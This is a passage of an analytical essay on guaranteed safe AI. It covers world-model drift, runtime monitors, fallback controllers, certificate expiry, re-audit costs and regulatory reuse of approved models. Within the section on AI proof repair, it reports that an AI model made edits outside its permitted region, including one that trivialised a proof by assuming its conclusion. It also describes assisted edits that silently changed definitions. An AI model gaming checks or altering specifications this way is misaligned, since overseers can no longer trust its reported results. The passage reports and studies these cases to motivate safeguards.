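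The formula also treats ε as constant, but drift makes it grow. Suppose ε is one in a million just after the audit and doubles every three months. The guarantee then falls from 97% for the first year to 59% for the second and close to zero for the third.

### Why ε is hard to know

An operator can estimate ε by running the model alongside the real grid and counting the errors. If N hours pass without an error, and each hour has the same independent chance of one, the operator can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/N. Showing that ε is below 0.0001 would take 30,000 error-free hours, or 3.4 years. A 99% guarantee for a whole year requires an ε of about 0.00000115, which would take some 300 years to show. The grid would have changed many times by then, so early results would be weak evidence about later error rates.

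Stricter targets are even harder to verify by testing. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving lorry whose acceptable risk of a death is one in 100 million hours. Testing alone would need about 300 million hours without a death to support that figure, and the result would hold only for roads and traffic like those in the test.

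*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, distinguishes the changes engineers can foresee from those they can't. If a company trains a self-driving car in San Francisco and plans to use it in Boston, it can prepare for the different weather. It can't prepare in the same way for situations nobody has thought of, and no mathematical result guarantees that a learned system will be as accurate in use as it was in the laboratory.

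An ε measured under human dispatchers may also be too low for an AI whose search for cheap schedules leads it to the model's errors. In practice, the auditors set ε partly by judgement, and the 0.42 is no more reliable than that judgement.

### How a monitor checks the model

The operator can check during operation whether the model is failing, instead of estimating in advance how often it will fail. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a runtime monitor for this check from the verified model itself.

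Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the water level x and chooses a flow f at least once every T seconds. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate f, and the controller must choose f between −1 and (m − x)/T, where m is the tank's capacity. A theorem prover can show that every run of this model keeps the level between 0 and m.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.5 and T is one second, so the largest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres a second. If the controller chooses 0.8, the monitor blocks the choice before the valve moves and starts a verified fail-safe action, such as stopping the inflow. If the controller chooses 0.4, the monitor allows it, and the model predicts a level of 9.9 litres after one second. If the sensor then reads 9.97 because rain is getting in, the safety proof no longer applies, because in the model the level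 cannot rise from 9.5 to 9.97 in one second at that flow. The monitor then starts the fail-safe action.

For more complicated systems, it is hard to know exactly what to compare. ModelPlex expresses the comparison as a logical condition, which holds if the model has any run that leads from the readings before a step to the readings after it. The theorem prover turns that condition into arithmetic on the sensor values, which a computer can evaluate in every cycle. If the condition holds, the step is one of the model's own steps, all of which the original proof has shown to be safe. The monitor therefore comes with a proof that any step that passes is safe.

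Changes between two readings are harder to cover. If rain adds 0.7 litres a second, the level reaches 10.6 before the next measurement and the tank overflows. Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, lists a prediction monitor for this as a third kind, after monitors for the controller's choices and for the model. It needs a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. If rain can add at most 0.1 litres a second, the controller must choose an inflow of at most 0.4 instead of 0.5 when the tank holds 9.5 litres. Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee is possible without such a limit. The monitor will still catch deviations at each reading, but the fail-safe action may come too late. Someone therefore has to audit this limit too, and drift can make it wrong.

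Later work has addressed other gaps in ModelPlex. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends it to systems whose sensors don't measure the exact state. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, which extends the proof to the program that runs, so that a bug in translating the monitor into code can't invalidate it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies ModelPlex to a neural network that controls a car. This doesn't require understanding the network, because the monitor needs only the values before and after each decision.

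### Alarms in a driving simulation

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) tested this kind of monitor on Autoware, a widely used open-source system for self-driving cars. Ishii proved that a simplified car model reaches its next target point at the right speed, and wrote a monitor by hand to check whether Autoware's behaviour stayed within the model's conditions. Two simulators then each ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. After the runs, Ishii cut the recordings into short stretches, about 2,000 to 2,800 per simulator, and applied the monitor to them.

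With a tolerance of 20 cm in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed, the results were as follows.

| Result | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the monitor and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Alarm, but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Alarm, and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Passed the monitor but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Didn't meet the proof's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

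No stretch that passed the monitor missed its target at any of the tolerances Ishii tried, and most alarms were justified. But in roughly a tenth of the stretches the proof didn't apply from the start, and for some tasks planning or control failures left no recording to analyse. The simple simulator moves the car by the same basic equations from which Ishii derived the formal model, so it could hardly have revealed errors in those equations. The experiment shows that the monitor can detect when a controller departs from the model, but it is much weaker evidence about drift on real roads.

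The position and speed tolerances have a large effect on false alarms. When Ishii tightened the position tolerance to 5 cm, the rate of alarms on stretches that reached their target rose to 6.6% in the simple simulator and 3.8% in the detailed one. Loosening the speed tolerance to 3.2 metres per second also raised the rate, to 4.5% and 6.4% respectively, because the conditions on position and speed interact.

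If the grid's monitor raised a false alarm in 1.1% of hours, it would raise 96 a year. As an illustration, each might cost £200 for an engineer's review and £600 for an hour on the fallback schedule, which burns 60 MW more gas than the cheapest schedule that passes. False alarms would then cost about £77,000 a year, or £9 per schedule. If the false-alarm rate were 6.6%, they would cost £53 per schedule, more than twice the £22 for certification itself.

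### What a monitor misses

A monitor can't detect a change in something it doesn't measure, which is why a flow meter would not have revealed the false line rating in July. It can also miss a change in something it does measure if the model's range is wide. Suppose blade wear cuts the wind farm's output by a tenth. On an ordinary evening the farm now produces 171 MW instead of 190, well within the range of 120 to 260 MW. The monitor raises no alarm until a nearly calm evening, when output falls to 108 MW and the certificate is false. A more cautious model has a wider range, so it causes fewer false alarms but hides more drift.

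The operator can therefore learn more by recording how close the readings come to the edge of the range, not only whether they cross it. Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, since both may reveal a new way of failing before anyone gets hurt. However, some near misses don't show up in the measurements. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car will record that it kept the required two metres. To recognise the near miss, it would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Similarly, the grid's flow may stay under its limit only because a dispatcher asked a factory to shut down for an hour.

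A certificate guarantees safety only if the world model is right, so it still makes sense to monitor for evidence that the model is wrong. A critic commenting under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* supports monitoring but calls it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional. The critic has a point about the name, since a guarantee that needs constant supervision is weaker than the word suggests.

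### Switching to a backup

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that an alarm is useful only if something acts on it. The usual arrangement is Simplex, in which a monitor determines when a cautious controller takes over. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex works the same way, but it adds a proof that the monitor is correct, and it checks the whole model, not only the controller's decisions.

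The switch has to happen while the backup can still bring the system back to safety. In the black-box version that Ammann describes, the backup takes over at the next step if two more steps under the advanced controller would make recovery impossible. For the grid, the deadline for switching depends on how fast the gas power station can raise its output. If it gains 5 MW a minute, going from 390 to 450 MW takes 12 minutes. If the line can tolerate a small overload for 15 minutes, that leaves three minutes to detect the problem and switch.

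A backup also relies on a world model. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the backup a separate model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings, and a smaller specification that covers only the core of safety. There could be several such levels. The backup might then only have to stop the car without hitting anyone, not reach the destination. This is better than the arrangement on Ariane 5, where the backup shared every assumption of the unit it was supposed to replace. But even a cautious backup can fail if the world drifts far enough from its model. The grid's fallback schedule has a worst case of 440 MW, which is still within the limit after corrosion lowered it to 480 MW. It would exceed that limit if 70 MW of new chargers were also added.

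Running the fallback reduces performance, and the total cost depends on how long it runs. At the illustrative £600 an hour, the operator can easily afford to use it for an evening, but a full year would cost £5.3m, far more than the audit.

### Certificates that expire

A third defence is to limit how long anyone may rely on a certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. The time limit makes n smaller. At an ε of 0.0001, the guarantee for one day is 99.8%.

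But a renewal helps only if it adds new information. The grid already gets a new certificate every hour, each with a guarantee of 99.99%, and over a year these still multiply to 0.42. Rerunning the verifier can't reveal a corroded line. The expiry date therefore has to apply to the audit's findings, such as the line's rating, so that when the rating expires, someone tests the line again before the next certificate. Different findings could have different expiry dates. The rating might last five years and the method of forecasting demand only one, because charger purchases change demand faster than lines corrode.

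An expiry date limits how long drift can go undetected, though it does not itself detect drift. If drift can start at any time and only a renewal reveals it, it will go unnoticed for half the interval on average, which is 4,380 schedules with yearly renewals and 1,095 with quarterly ones. The operator pays for the additional renewals even when nothing has changed, and if the auditors are late, the region has to run on the fallback schedule at £14,400 a day.

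Delgrange would replace fixed dates with certificates that the agent updates as it collects data. For example, a warehouse robot that has learned mostly from the main corridor may discover a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. An adaptive certificate would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data. Robots could keep using well-known routes without needless renewals. However, Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of a model's error often assume that the data won't change, and drift violates that assumption.

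### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a comment in which Dietterich wrote, "Safety in an open world cannot be proved." An open world can contain things that nobody listed in advance. To be provably safe there, a system would have to recognise every situation it doesn't understand, and Dietterich maintains that no method can guarantee this. He describes an experiment in which an image classifier learned six kinds of object and was then tested on four new kinds. The network's internal representations of most new images were separate from those of the known objects, but some were mixed in with them. The network had learned only the features it needed to tell the six kinds apart, so it could not recognise those images as new. Training on far more varied data helps, but doesn't guarantee that a system will recognise everything new.

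Ammann replies that the model doesn't have to anticipate everything if monitors, backups and short horizons protect against its failures. She also excludes domains where chaotic dynamics dominate. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world reliably, so good enough models must be possible. This argument is weaker because even if such a model existed inside an AI, people might not be able to audit it, and it could become outdated once the AI began to act.

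For a power grid, Ammann's reply is mostly convincing. With a flow meter and a thermometer on the line, the operator can detect an overload even if the monitor can't identify the cause, because a new kind of charger or a cup final affects the line only through the power it carries. The operator usually has time to respond and has a safe fallback. The remaining danger is a change that acts faster than the gas-fired power station can respond, or that affects something nobody measures.

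Self-driving cars fall between the two positions. A monitor like Ishii's can check whether the car follows its planned path, but the plan depends on recognising what is on the road, and Dietterich's objection applies in full to that recognition. Stopping is often a good fallback, but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

Monitoring helps little when a single output can do irreversible harm. If a company ships a DNA sequence that the model wrongly cleared, a backup controller cannot recall it, and a certificate that expires the next day offers no protection. In such domains, safety depends on the model being right before the output is released. Chatbots, which Ammann excludes, are an even clearer case for Dietterich.

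Dietterich concludes that safety is a never-ending control problem, and that the controller includes the organisations that run and regulate the system. These organisations can drift too, through budget cuts and staff reductions. If the grid operator employs a small team to respond to alarms and investigate near misses for £300,000 a year (again illustrative), that adds £34 to each schedule. With the £9 for false alarms, a certified schedule then costs £65 instead of £22, not counting any re-audit after a real alarm. The first audit would still pay for itself, but in 1.7 years instead of 1.3. After several years without a real alarm, the team will look like an easy saving, even though the model is then more likely to be out of date.

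## What a re-audit costs

In the long run, a certified output costs v + a + λR/q, so the cost of renewal depends on how often re-audits happen (λ) and what each one costs (R). R is hard to estimate because nobody seems to have published the cost of re-auditing a world model for guaranteed safe AI. The closest measurements come from verified software, where some teams have recorded how much work they had to do on their proofs after a change.

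Suppose that a re-audit of the grid model costs £500,000, a quarter of the first audit. The split below is illustrative, like the total.

| Part of the re-audit | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what changed | £70,000 | Tests on the line, analysis of new demand data |
| Reviewing the changed assumptions and their interactions | £300,000 | Eighteen months of one specialist's time |
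| Repairing proofs | £29,000 | Updating the general proofs about the line |
| Recertifying outputs in use | £200 | 100 stored certificates at £2 each |
| Lost service | £100,800 | One week on the fallback schedule |

Review is the largest part of a re-audit because reviewers have to check assumptions in pairs as well as individually. Two assumptions can each seem reasonable but be wrong in combination, as when a heatwave both lowers the power line's rating and raises demand. A model with 40 assumptions has 780 pairs that might interact. Replacing five of the assumptions, an eighth of the total, means rechecking 185 pairs, nearly a quarter.

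The costs would break down differently for other systems. The grid has few certificates to renew, since each schedule lasts an hour. A manufacturer with 50,000 certified controllers in customers' buildings would pay £1.1m to recheck them all at £22 each, unless it could show that most of the certificates remain valid after the change. Lost service could also become the largest cost, since three months on the fallback schedule would cost £1.3m. The table includes only a week because it assumes that the operator quickly adopts a cautious correction and returns to normal schedules while the specialists work.

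### Updating the proof of the seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that its C code does only what a formal specification allows. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and the proof had 200,000 lines, which would make a stack of paper half a metre high, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group behind it.

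*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first proof of the seL4 kernel took 20.5 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. About nine person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can use, and 11 into the proofs about seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected that repeating the work on a new kernel would take only six. They also recorded how much effort later changes took.

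| Change | Size of the change | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day's programming | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | A day's design and programming | Under 0.25 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months of design and programming | 18–24 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 12 person-months |
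| Specification that leaves no choices open | Almost no change to the code | 18.5 person-months |

The reply capabilities took far more proof work than their size suggests. A capability is a token that permits a program to do something, and a reply capability permits it to answer one message and then disappears. The existing proof relied on strict conditions for creating and deleting capabilities, but reply capabilities were created and deleted during ordinary message passing, when some of those conditions were false. The team had to change several invariants, facts that must hold at all times, and prove them again for the whole kernel. This took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

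A world model could have the same problem. Making the line's rating depend on temperature would add only one variable to the grid model, but auditors would have to recheck most of the model, because a heatwave affects other parts of the grid too.

In the last change in the table, the team revised the specification to prove a stronger property, that the kernel doesn't leak information between programs. The new specification had to settle every choice the old one had left open. Updating the earlier proofs to match took almost as long as the 20.4 person-months spent on the new confidentiality proofs.

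Klein and colleagues say that they can't give a general formula for such costs. Gerwin Klein, one of the maintainers, wrote on the project's mailing list in 2015 that predicting the cost of a new proof is "a bit of a black art". He said that many cases are easy, but a change to something central may invalidate much of the proof. This makes it hard for an operator to budget for R, since the costs in the table range from two days to two years.

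Proofs can need work even when neither the code nor the specification has changed. By 2021 the seL4 proofs had grown to a million lines, and Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, list theorem prover updates among the changes they have to deal with. They recommend hiding details behind abstractions so that most changes don't affect the proofs. But a change that breaks an abstraction can take a lot of work to accommodate.

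The need for a re-audit can also delay improvements, because a team may decide that a new proof isn't worth the effort yet. In 2014 the verified version of seL4's fastest message-passing routine took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the routine kept changing and each further gain was small. A grid operator would face the same choice if a better wind forecast would save gas but require a re-audit.

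### Amazon's automatic reruns

The proofs for Amazon's s2n library, which sets up encrypted connections, seem to take much less work to maintain. They run again automatically whenever a programmer proposes a change. In about the first year, they ran 956 times, and engineers had to update them by hand three times. Many of those runs followed changes to code that the proofs don't cover, so the ratio overstates how well the proofs hold up when code changes. Still, three manual updates in about a year is very little for proofs that took three to eight months each to build.

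*Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto* (Peng, 2024) reports a similar rate for Amazon's general cryptographic library, with about 16 proof fixes for 616 proposed code changes in 2023, or 2.6%. A full rerun takes 30 minutes.

These rates are low partly because automatic solvers do most of the proving, but also because the specifications hardly change. One of the standards that s2n implements dates from 2002 and had been updated only once, with no change to the behaviour it requires. In guaranteed safe AI terms, each new version of the code is a new output, and rerunning its proof counts towards v. Amazon's figures are therefore good evidence that v can stay low for years, but weak evidence about R, the cost of a change to the model or the specification. The seL4 record is more relevant to R because new features there changed the specification too.

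### AI proof repair

Klein and Kolanski wrote in 2021 that automatic proof repair was still at an early stage. AI has since made small repairs cheap. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol twelve failed proofs from four of their own projects, written for Isabelle, the theorem prover used to verify seL4. They ran each of five repair workflows three times on each proof, and 138 of the 180 runs produced a valid repair. The whole experiment used just under two million tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge, or about 14,000 per valid repair. At an illustrative £20 per million tokens, each valid repair cost about 29p.

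Half of the failures came from the projects' real history, and the researchers created the other half by deleting working proofs. The three workflows that allowed several attempts restored the deleted proofs every time but repaired the historical failures in only 38 of 54 runs. Tests on artificial damage may therefore overstate how well AI would repair proofs after a real change.

In six runs, Isabelle accepted a repair that changed text the AI was not allowed to edit. One of these repairs added the theorem's conclusion to its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. Woodcock and colleagues therefore use a second program that compares the files before and after each repair and rejects any change outside the permitted region. When the AI could return only the body of the proof, it made no such changes and still produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs.

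That restriction is sensible, but it rules out the most laborious kind of repair. After the seL4 team added reply capabilities, some of the old invariants were false, so no new proof body could have proved them. In a case like this, someone has to permit the AI to change the invariants, and a person should then read the new ones.

Two other papers support this. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) reports that a mechanical edit inserting one name fixed 109 of 139 eligible proofs that had failed after a program was reorganised. The paper warns that this doesn't measure proof repair in general. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) comes closer to a re-audit. Its agent automatically updates a compiler's correctness proofs, even after a change to the formal account of what programs do, which corresponds to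 the world model here.

seL4 itself has been harder for AI. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) still calls proof development there largely human-driven. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two general reasoning models failed on a typical seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of error messages. Both papers date from early 2026, and newer models may well succeed.

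Proofs that are easy to generate also need supervision. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large AI formalisation in which the team used five checks for proof shortcuts and altered statements, plus a review of the mathematics. In one month, the team merged 74 updates to the agents' instructions, the review prompts and the automatic tests. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) shows what can happen without such checks. The developers had used ChatGPT to explore proofs about a two-tank system, and a later comparison with their original outline revealed changes to definitions, assumptions and public claims, even though Isabelle had accepted each edit. The paper calls this "theory drift" and leaves developers to judge whether a model is adequate.

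### How well people review specifications

All these figures measure proof effort. They leave out the time people need to decide whether a revised model still describes the world, which is the largest part of the grid's re-audit. Nuclear regulators' review times come closer to measuring that work. Hardly anyone seems to have timed it for formal specifications, though a few studies have tested how well people do it.

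In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether specifications for a simple game of capture the flag were valid, meaning that every plan that met the specification would win the game. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards approval, so they did worst on specifications that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the logic into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were particularly prone to overconfidence.

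Only 13 of the 62 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and none had months to study one system, so professional auditors should do much better. The bias towards approval is still a concern, and it may be stronger in a re-audit than in a first audit because the model has apparently worked for years.

The evidence on time is thinner and consists of impressions rather than measured times. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), carried out at Bosch, 44% of participants rated identifying inconsistent specifications as slow, and 17% rated it as fast. Several said the speed depends on the number and complexity of the specifications.

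Careful reading can find errors. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one researcher with experience in Lean read 300 specifications without help from AI. The team confirmed errors in 22 of them, 21 found by this reading and only one more by proving a correctness theorem. In seL4, by contrast, the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed one, about half of them because of bugs. That stage compared two descriptions of the kernel that people had written largely separately, so it could expose mistakes in either. If AI takes over such proofs, it has to report these mismatches to people instead of silently changing one description to fit the other.

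Revisions can also add errors. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 edits to a specification against the program it described and found that five introduced false claims. Auditors therefore have to check the corrections made during a re-audit as well as the old assumptions.

### If proofs become nearly free

Ammann argues that as machines do more of the proving, trust will come to rest on specifications and assumptions. Judging by the seL4 figures, human effort would shift to them too. Writing seL4's abstract specification took four person-months, about 3% of the combined effort of writing it and completing the proofs. If machines had done all the proving, writing the specification would have been nearly all of the human work in those two tasks. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) already describes such a workflow, in which an AI agent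 writes the program and proof with a high degree of autonomy once the verification target is settled.

Making proofs easier to produce could even increase the total amount of review. Klein, Andronick and colleagues found in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the length of a proof in seL4 grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement, so doubling the statement roughly quadruples the proof. This has discouraged people from writing long statements. If AI wrote the proofs, that deterrent would disappear, and auditors might have much larger models to read.

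For software, the same paper suggests proving short properties of a long specification, for example that one program can't read another's data. People then don't have to rely only on reading the specification line by line to trust it. This works less well for a world model, because such proofs can't expose a false line rating. Ammann hopes that new tools will point auditors to edge cases and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee the work of many AI agents. This is one of the programme's goals, and no saving has been measured yet.

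In the illustrative bill for the grid, R would fall only from £500,000 to £471,000 if proof repair were free. For a project like seL4, where proofs are most of the work, the reduction could be very large. Ammann's claim about where trust concentrates is therefore convincing, but the saving it implies is much larger for software than for physical systems.

### The grid with renewals

At the illustrative prices, certification saves £178 per schedule, or about £1.56m a year, before renewals. With R at £500,000, the net saving depends heavily on the number of re-audits.

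| Re-audits a year | Renewal cost per schedule | Total running cost per schedule | Time to recover the first audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £22 | 1.3 years |
| 1 | £57 | £79 | 1.9 years |
| 2 | £114 | £136 | 3.6 years |
| 3 | £171 | £193 | 34 years |
| 4 | £228 | £250 | Never |

Above about 3.1 re-audits a year, renewals use up the whole saving, and the operator would do better to pay engineers to review each schedule. Even if proof repair were free, that limit would rise only to 3.3.

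Adding the £377,000 a year for false alarms and the team that responds to them lowers the limit to about 2.4 re-audits a year. Two would still be affordable, but the operator would then need 11 years to recover the cost of the first audit. A region whose grid changes that fast will probably need a new model long before then.

### How often to re-audit

An operator who re-audits rarely saves money but relies on an increasingly outdated model. Suppose that the expected loss from drift is zero just after a re-audit and then grows steadily, so that after t years it is running at d·t pounds a year. Over an interval of T years the losses add up to dT²/2, or dT/2 a year on average. Re-audits cost R/T a year. The total yearly cost is

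R/T + dT/2

Lengthening the interval slightly reduces the first term at a rate of R/T² and increases the second at a rate of d/2. The total is lowest when these rates are equal:

T = √(2R/d)

For the grid, suppose that an accident does £1m of damage, and that the accident rate rises to one every four years after one year of drift and one every two years after two years of drift. Then d is £250,000, and the best interval is √(1,000,000/250,000) = 2 years. Re-audits and drift each cost £250,000 a year, for a total of £500,000 a year, or £57 per schedule. Halving or doubling the interval raises the total by only a quarter, to £625,000 a year, so a rough estimate of d is good enough.

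At the best interval, the cost of re-audits always equals the expected losses from drift. If both must fit within the £1.56m that certification saves each year, and if engineers reviewing each schedule would have avoided those losses, the limit falls from 3.1 re-audits a year to about 1.6.

When R falls, the total cost falls by a smaller proportion, because a lower R makes more frequent re-audits worthwhile. If R fell to a quarter of its present value, the operator would re-audit twice as often, and the total cost would halve.

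The formula assumes that a re-audit resets the expected loss to zero, which is optimistic given the studies of human review. If each re-audit removes only half of the accumulated loss rate, the average loss settles over many cycles at 1.5dT a year instead of 0.5dT, and the best interval becomes √(R/(1.5d)). For the grid, that is about 14 months instead of two years, and the yearly cost rises from £500,000 to £866,000.

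Steady growth is also an assumption. It suits gradual changes such as corrosion, but not the arrival of 10,000 car chargers in one spring. To handle sudden changes, the operator should treat T as the maximum wait and start a re-audit as soon as a monitor or planning notice shows that the model is out of date.

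## Regulators that approve a model once and reuse it

The time people need to review a model's assumptions was the largest part of the grid's re-audit estimate, and it was a guess. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, routinely does similar reviews. A company with a new method for analysing reactor safety can describe it in a "topical report". NRC staff review the report once, and many plants can then cite it in their own applications.

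The NRC uses its topical report process to avoid "repeated reviews of the same subject", according to its staff instruction *Topical Report Process* (2009). Dalrymple and colleagues hope guaranteed safe AI will also avoid repeated reviews.

A topical report must cover a subject that NRC staff can evaluate without reference to a particular plant, such as a component design or an analytical model. It should also apply to several plants or applications and make those applications quicker to review. In guaranteed safe AI terms, an approved method is roughly the world model, the NRC's regulations are the specification, and each plant's application is an output.

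### From submission to approval

A report's sponsor is often a reactor manufacturer or an owners' group, through which owners of similar reactors act together. The NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022) divides the work into seven phases, from submission to release of an approved version.

Most sponsors first meet the staff to discuss what the report will cover and how long the review should take. Once the report arrives, managers estimate how many hours each team of specialists will need and whether to hire contractors. The staff then check whether the report is complete enough to review. They finish this check within 60 days for a complex report. They don't review concepts or preliminary work.

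When the detailed review begins, the reviewers draft their safety evaluation and leave "holes" where they lack information. They then send the sponsor questions to fill them. They may also inspect the sponsor's calculations, and the NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2018) mentions confirmatory calculations. Any information they rely on must go on the official record. If the sponsor can't answer a question, the NRC may restrict how plants can use the report, or stop the review.

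Lawyers and an advisory committee on reactor safety may examine the evaluation before the NRC issues it. The sponsor then has three to six months to submit a clean copy that combines the report, the evaluation, and the questions and answers. Plants may cite this copy only after staff compare it with what they reviewed. Like the hash on a grid schedule, the comparison ties the approval to one exact text.

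### How long the first review takes

In 2009 the NRC aimed to issue its final evaluation within two years. *Topical Report Process* (2009), a handout from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, refers to a target of two or three years. Since 2022 the NRC has had four review tracks.

| Track | Type of report | Planned time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Complex, new or revised | Up to 2 years |
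| Compressed | Less complicated, few questions expected | 1 year |
| Uncomplicated | Minor revision, no questions expected | 6–12 months |
| Confirmation | Earlier evaluation still holds | 3–6 months |

The shorter tracks resemble those in the NRC's *Topical Report Transformation Working Group Recommendations*, which responded to industry concerns about delay. The group noted that staff wrote a detailed evaluation of every report, even simple ones. It proposed that staff instead fill in a standard form with a few sentences of evaluation when a small change didn't affect the earlier conclusions.

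These times include waiting as well as work, so they don't show how many staff hours a review takes. NEI suggested that reviews started late and had low priority. The working group mentions 40 hours for one reviewer to understand a 50-page report, but only as an assumption in an example.

In the example, "tiger teams" put two experienced reviewers on each subject instead of one reviewer and a part-time checker. Reading takes 80 staff hours instead of 40, but the two reviewers reach conclusions faster together. The group expected such teams to finish in 9 to 12 months instead of two years. It advised against using them for new technical areas, where staff lack the experience to work that quickly.

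It also considered them unnecessary for very familiar subjects. The NRC has reviewed more than 30 reports on predicting when boiling water stops cooling the fuel properly, and has published a guide to reviewing them. Audits of similar world models might become easier in the same way, which would help Ammann's plan for many narrow applications. The first audit in each field would still be slow.

The NRC charges the sponsor the full cost of the review. If it waives the fee, other licence holders pay, according to the NRC's *Topical Report Submittal Procedure*. Members of an owners' group could also share the cost.

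### What each plant still has to show

Even after the NRC approves a topical report, every plant that cites it must show that its own use falls within the report's conditions, according to the NRC's *General Information on Topical Reports*. Staff verify this in each licensing action, and the NRC considers the step essential.

The restrictions on an approved report are either limitations or conditions. A limitation defines where the method applies. For example, a model may work at all pressures, but the approval may cover only some of them. A condition is something the plant has to do or supply, such as its own data showing that it meets the safety criteria. For the grid, the 25°C ceiling on air temperature would be a limitation, and requiring a fresh reading of the battery's charge would be a condition.

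According to the NRC's *Governing Regulations and Requirements for Topical Reports*, a plant that wants to use a method outside its limits must provide a full independent analysis. If a plant cites a report that the NRC hasn't approved yet, staff may review the relevant parts for that plant, wait for the general approval, or reject the application if the extra review would take far too long. A review for one plant doesn't approve the method for others. This rule is useful for world models too, because an auditor who has checked a model for one region may never have looked at the parts that matter in another.

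### The industry's complaint

NEI complained that final evaluations often contained unexpected limitations and conditions, which sponsors sometimes discovered only when they saw the draft. These restrictions reduced the number of plants that could use a report, gave each plant substantial extra work, or in some cases made the report unusable. NEI listed seven reports as examples. The restrictions had no impact on two of them, a moderate impact on three and a significant impact on two. NEI chose these reports for discussion, so they don't show how common the problem was.

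NEI accepted that sponsors were sometimes at fault, because they hadn't explained the intended uses or wouldn't pay for further justification. But it suggested that staff were reluctant to extend a review because they might miss the target date. A deadline can therefore shift work from the first audit to the later checks, where every user has to repeat it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a general review takes 1,000 staff hours, reviewing the same method for a single plant also takes 1,000, and confirming that a plant meets the conditions takes 100. For ten plants, one general review and ten checks take 2,000 hours, compared with 10,000 for ten separate reviews. If stricter conditions raise each check to 400 hours and exclude three plants, which then need full reviews, the total becomes 1,000 + 7 × 400 + 3 × 1,000 = 6,800 hours. The saving drops from 8,000 hours to 3,200.

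The restrictions may still be justified. If nobody has shown that a method works at high pressure, a plant that operates at high pressure shouldn't rely on it. NEI mainly wanted sponsors to get a timely chance to supply the missing justification. The instruction that took effect that December encouraged staff to warn sponsors early of likely restrictions, and the 2022 version made avoiding unnecessary restrictions a goal.

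### Why two uses can be enough

On the first set of invented figures, the general review breaks even by the second plant, since 1,000/(1,000 − 100) is about 1.1. The grid operator needed 11,240 schedules to break even.

The difference arises because, without a topical report, NRC staff would have to examine the whole method again for each plant, so each case-by-case review would cost about as much as the general review. An engineer who reviews one grid schedule, however, doesn't examine a whole model of the grid, so auditing the model costs 10,000 times as much as her review.

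Topical reports are therefore better evidence for reusing an audited model across AI systems or operators than for reusing it across outputs. If ten grid operators could share most of one audit, or one operator could keep its model when it replaced its AI, the saving would be like the NRC's. If a model serves only one AI in one region, reuse across schedules is the only way to recover its cost.

### When an error forces a new analysis

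If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to keep the fuel from overheating. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.46, requires plants to calculate how well this system would perform. One criterion limits the temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

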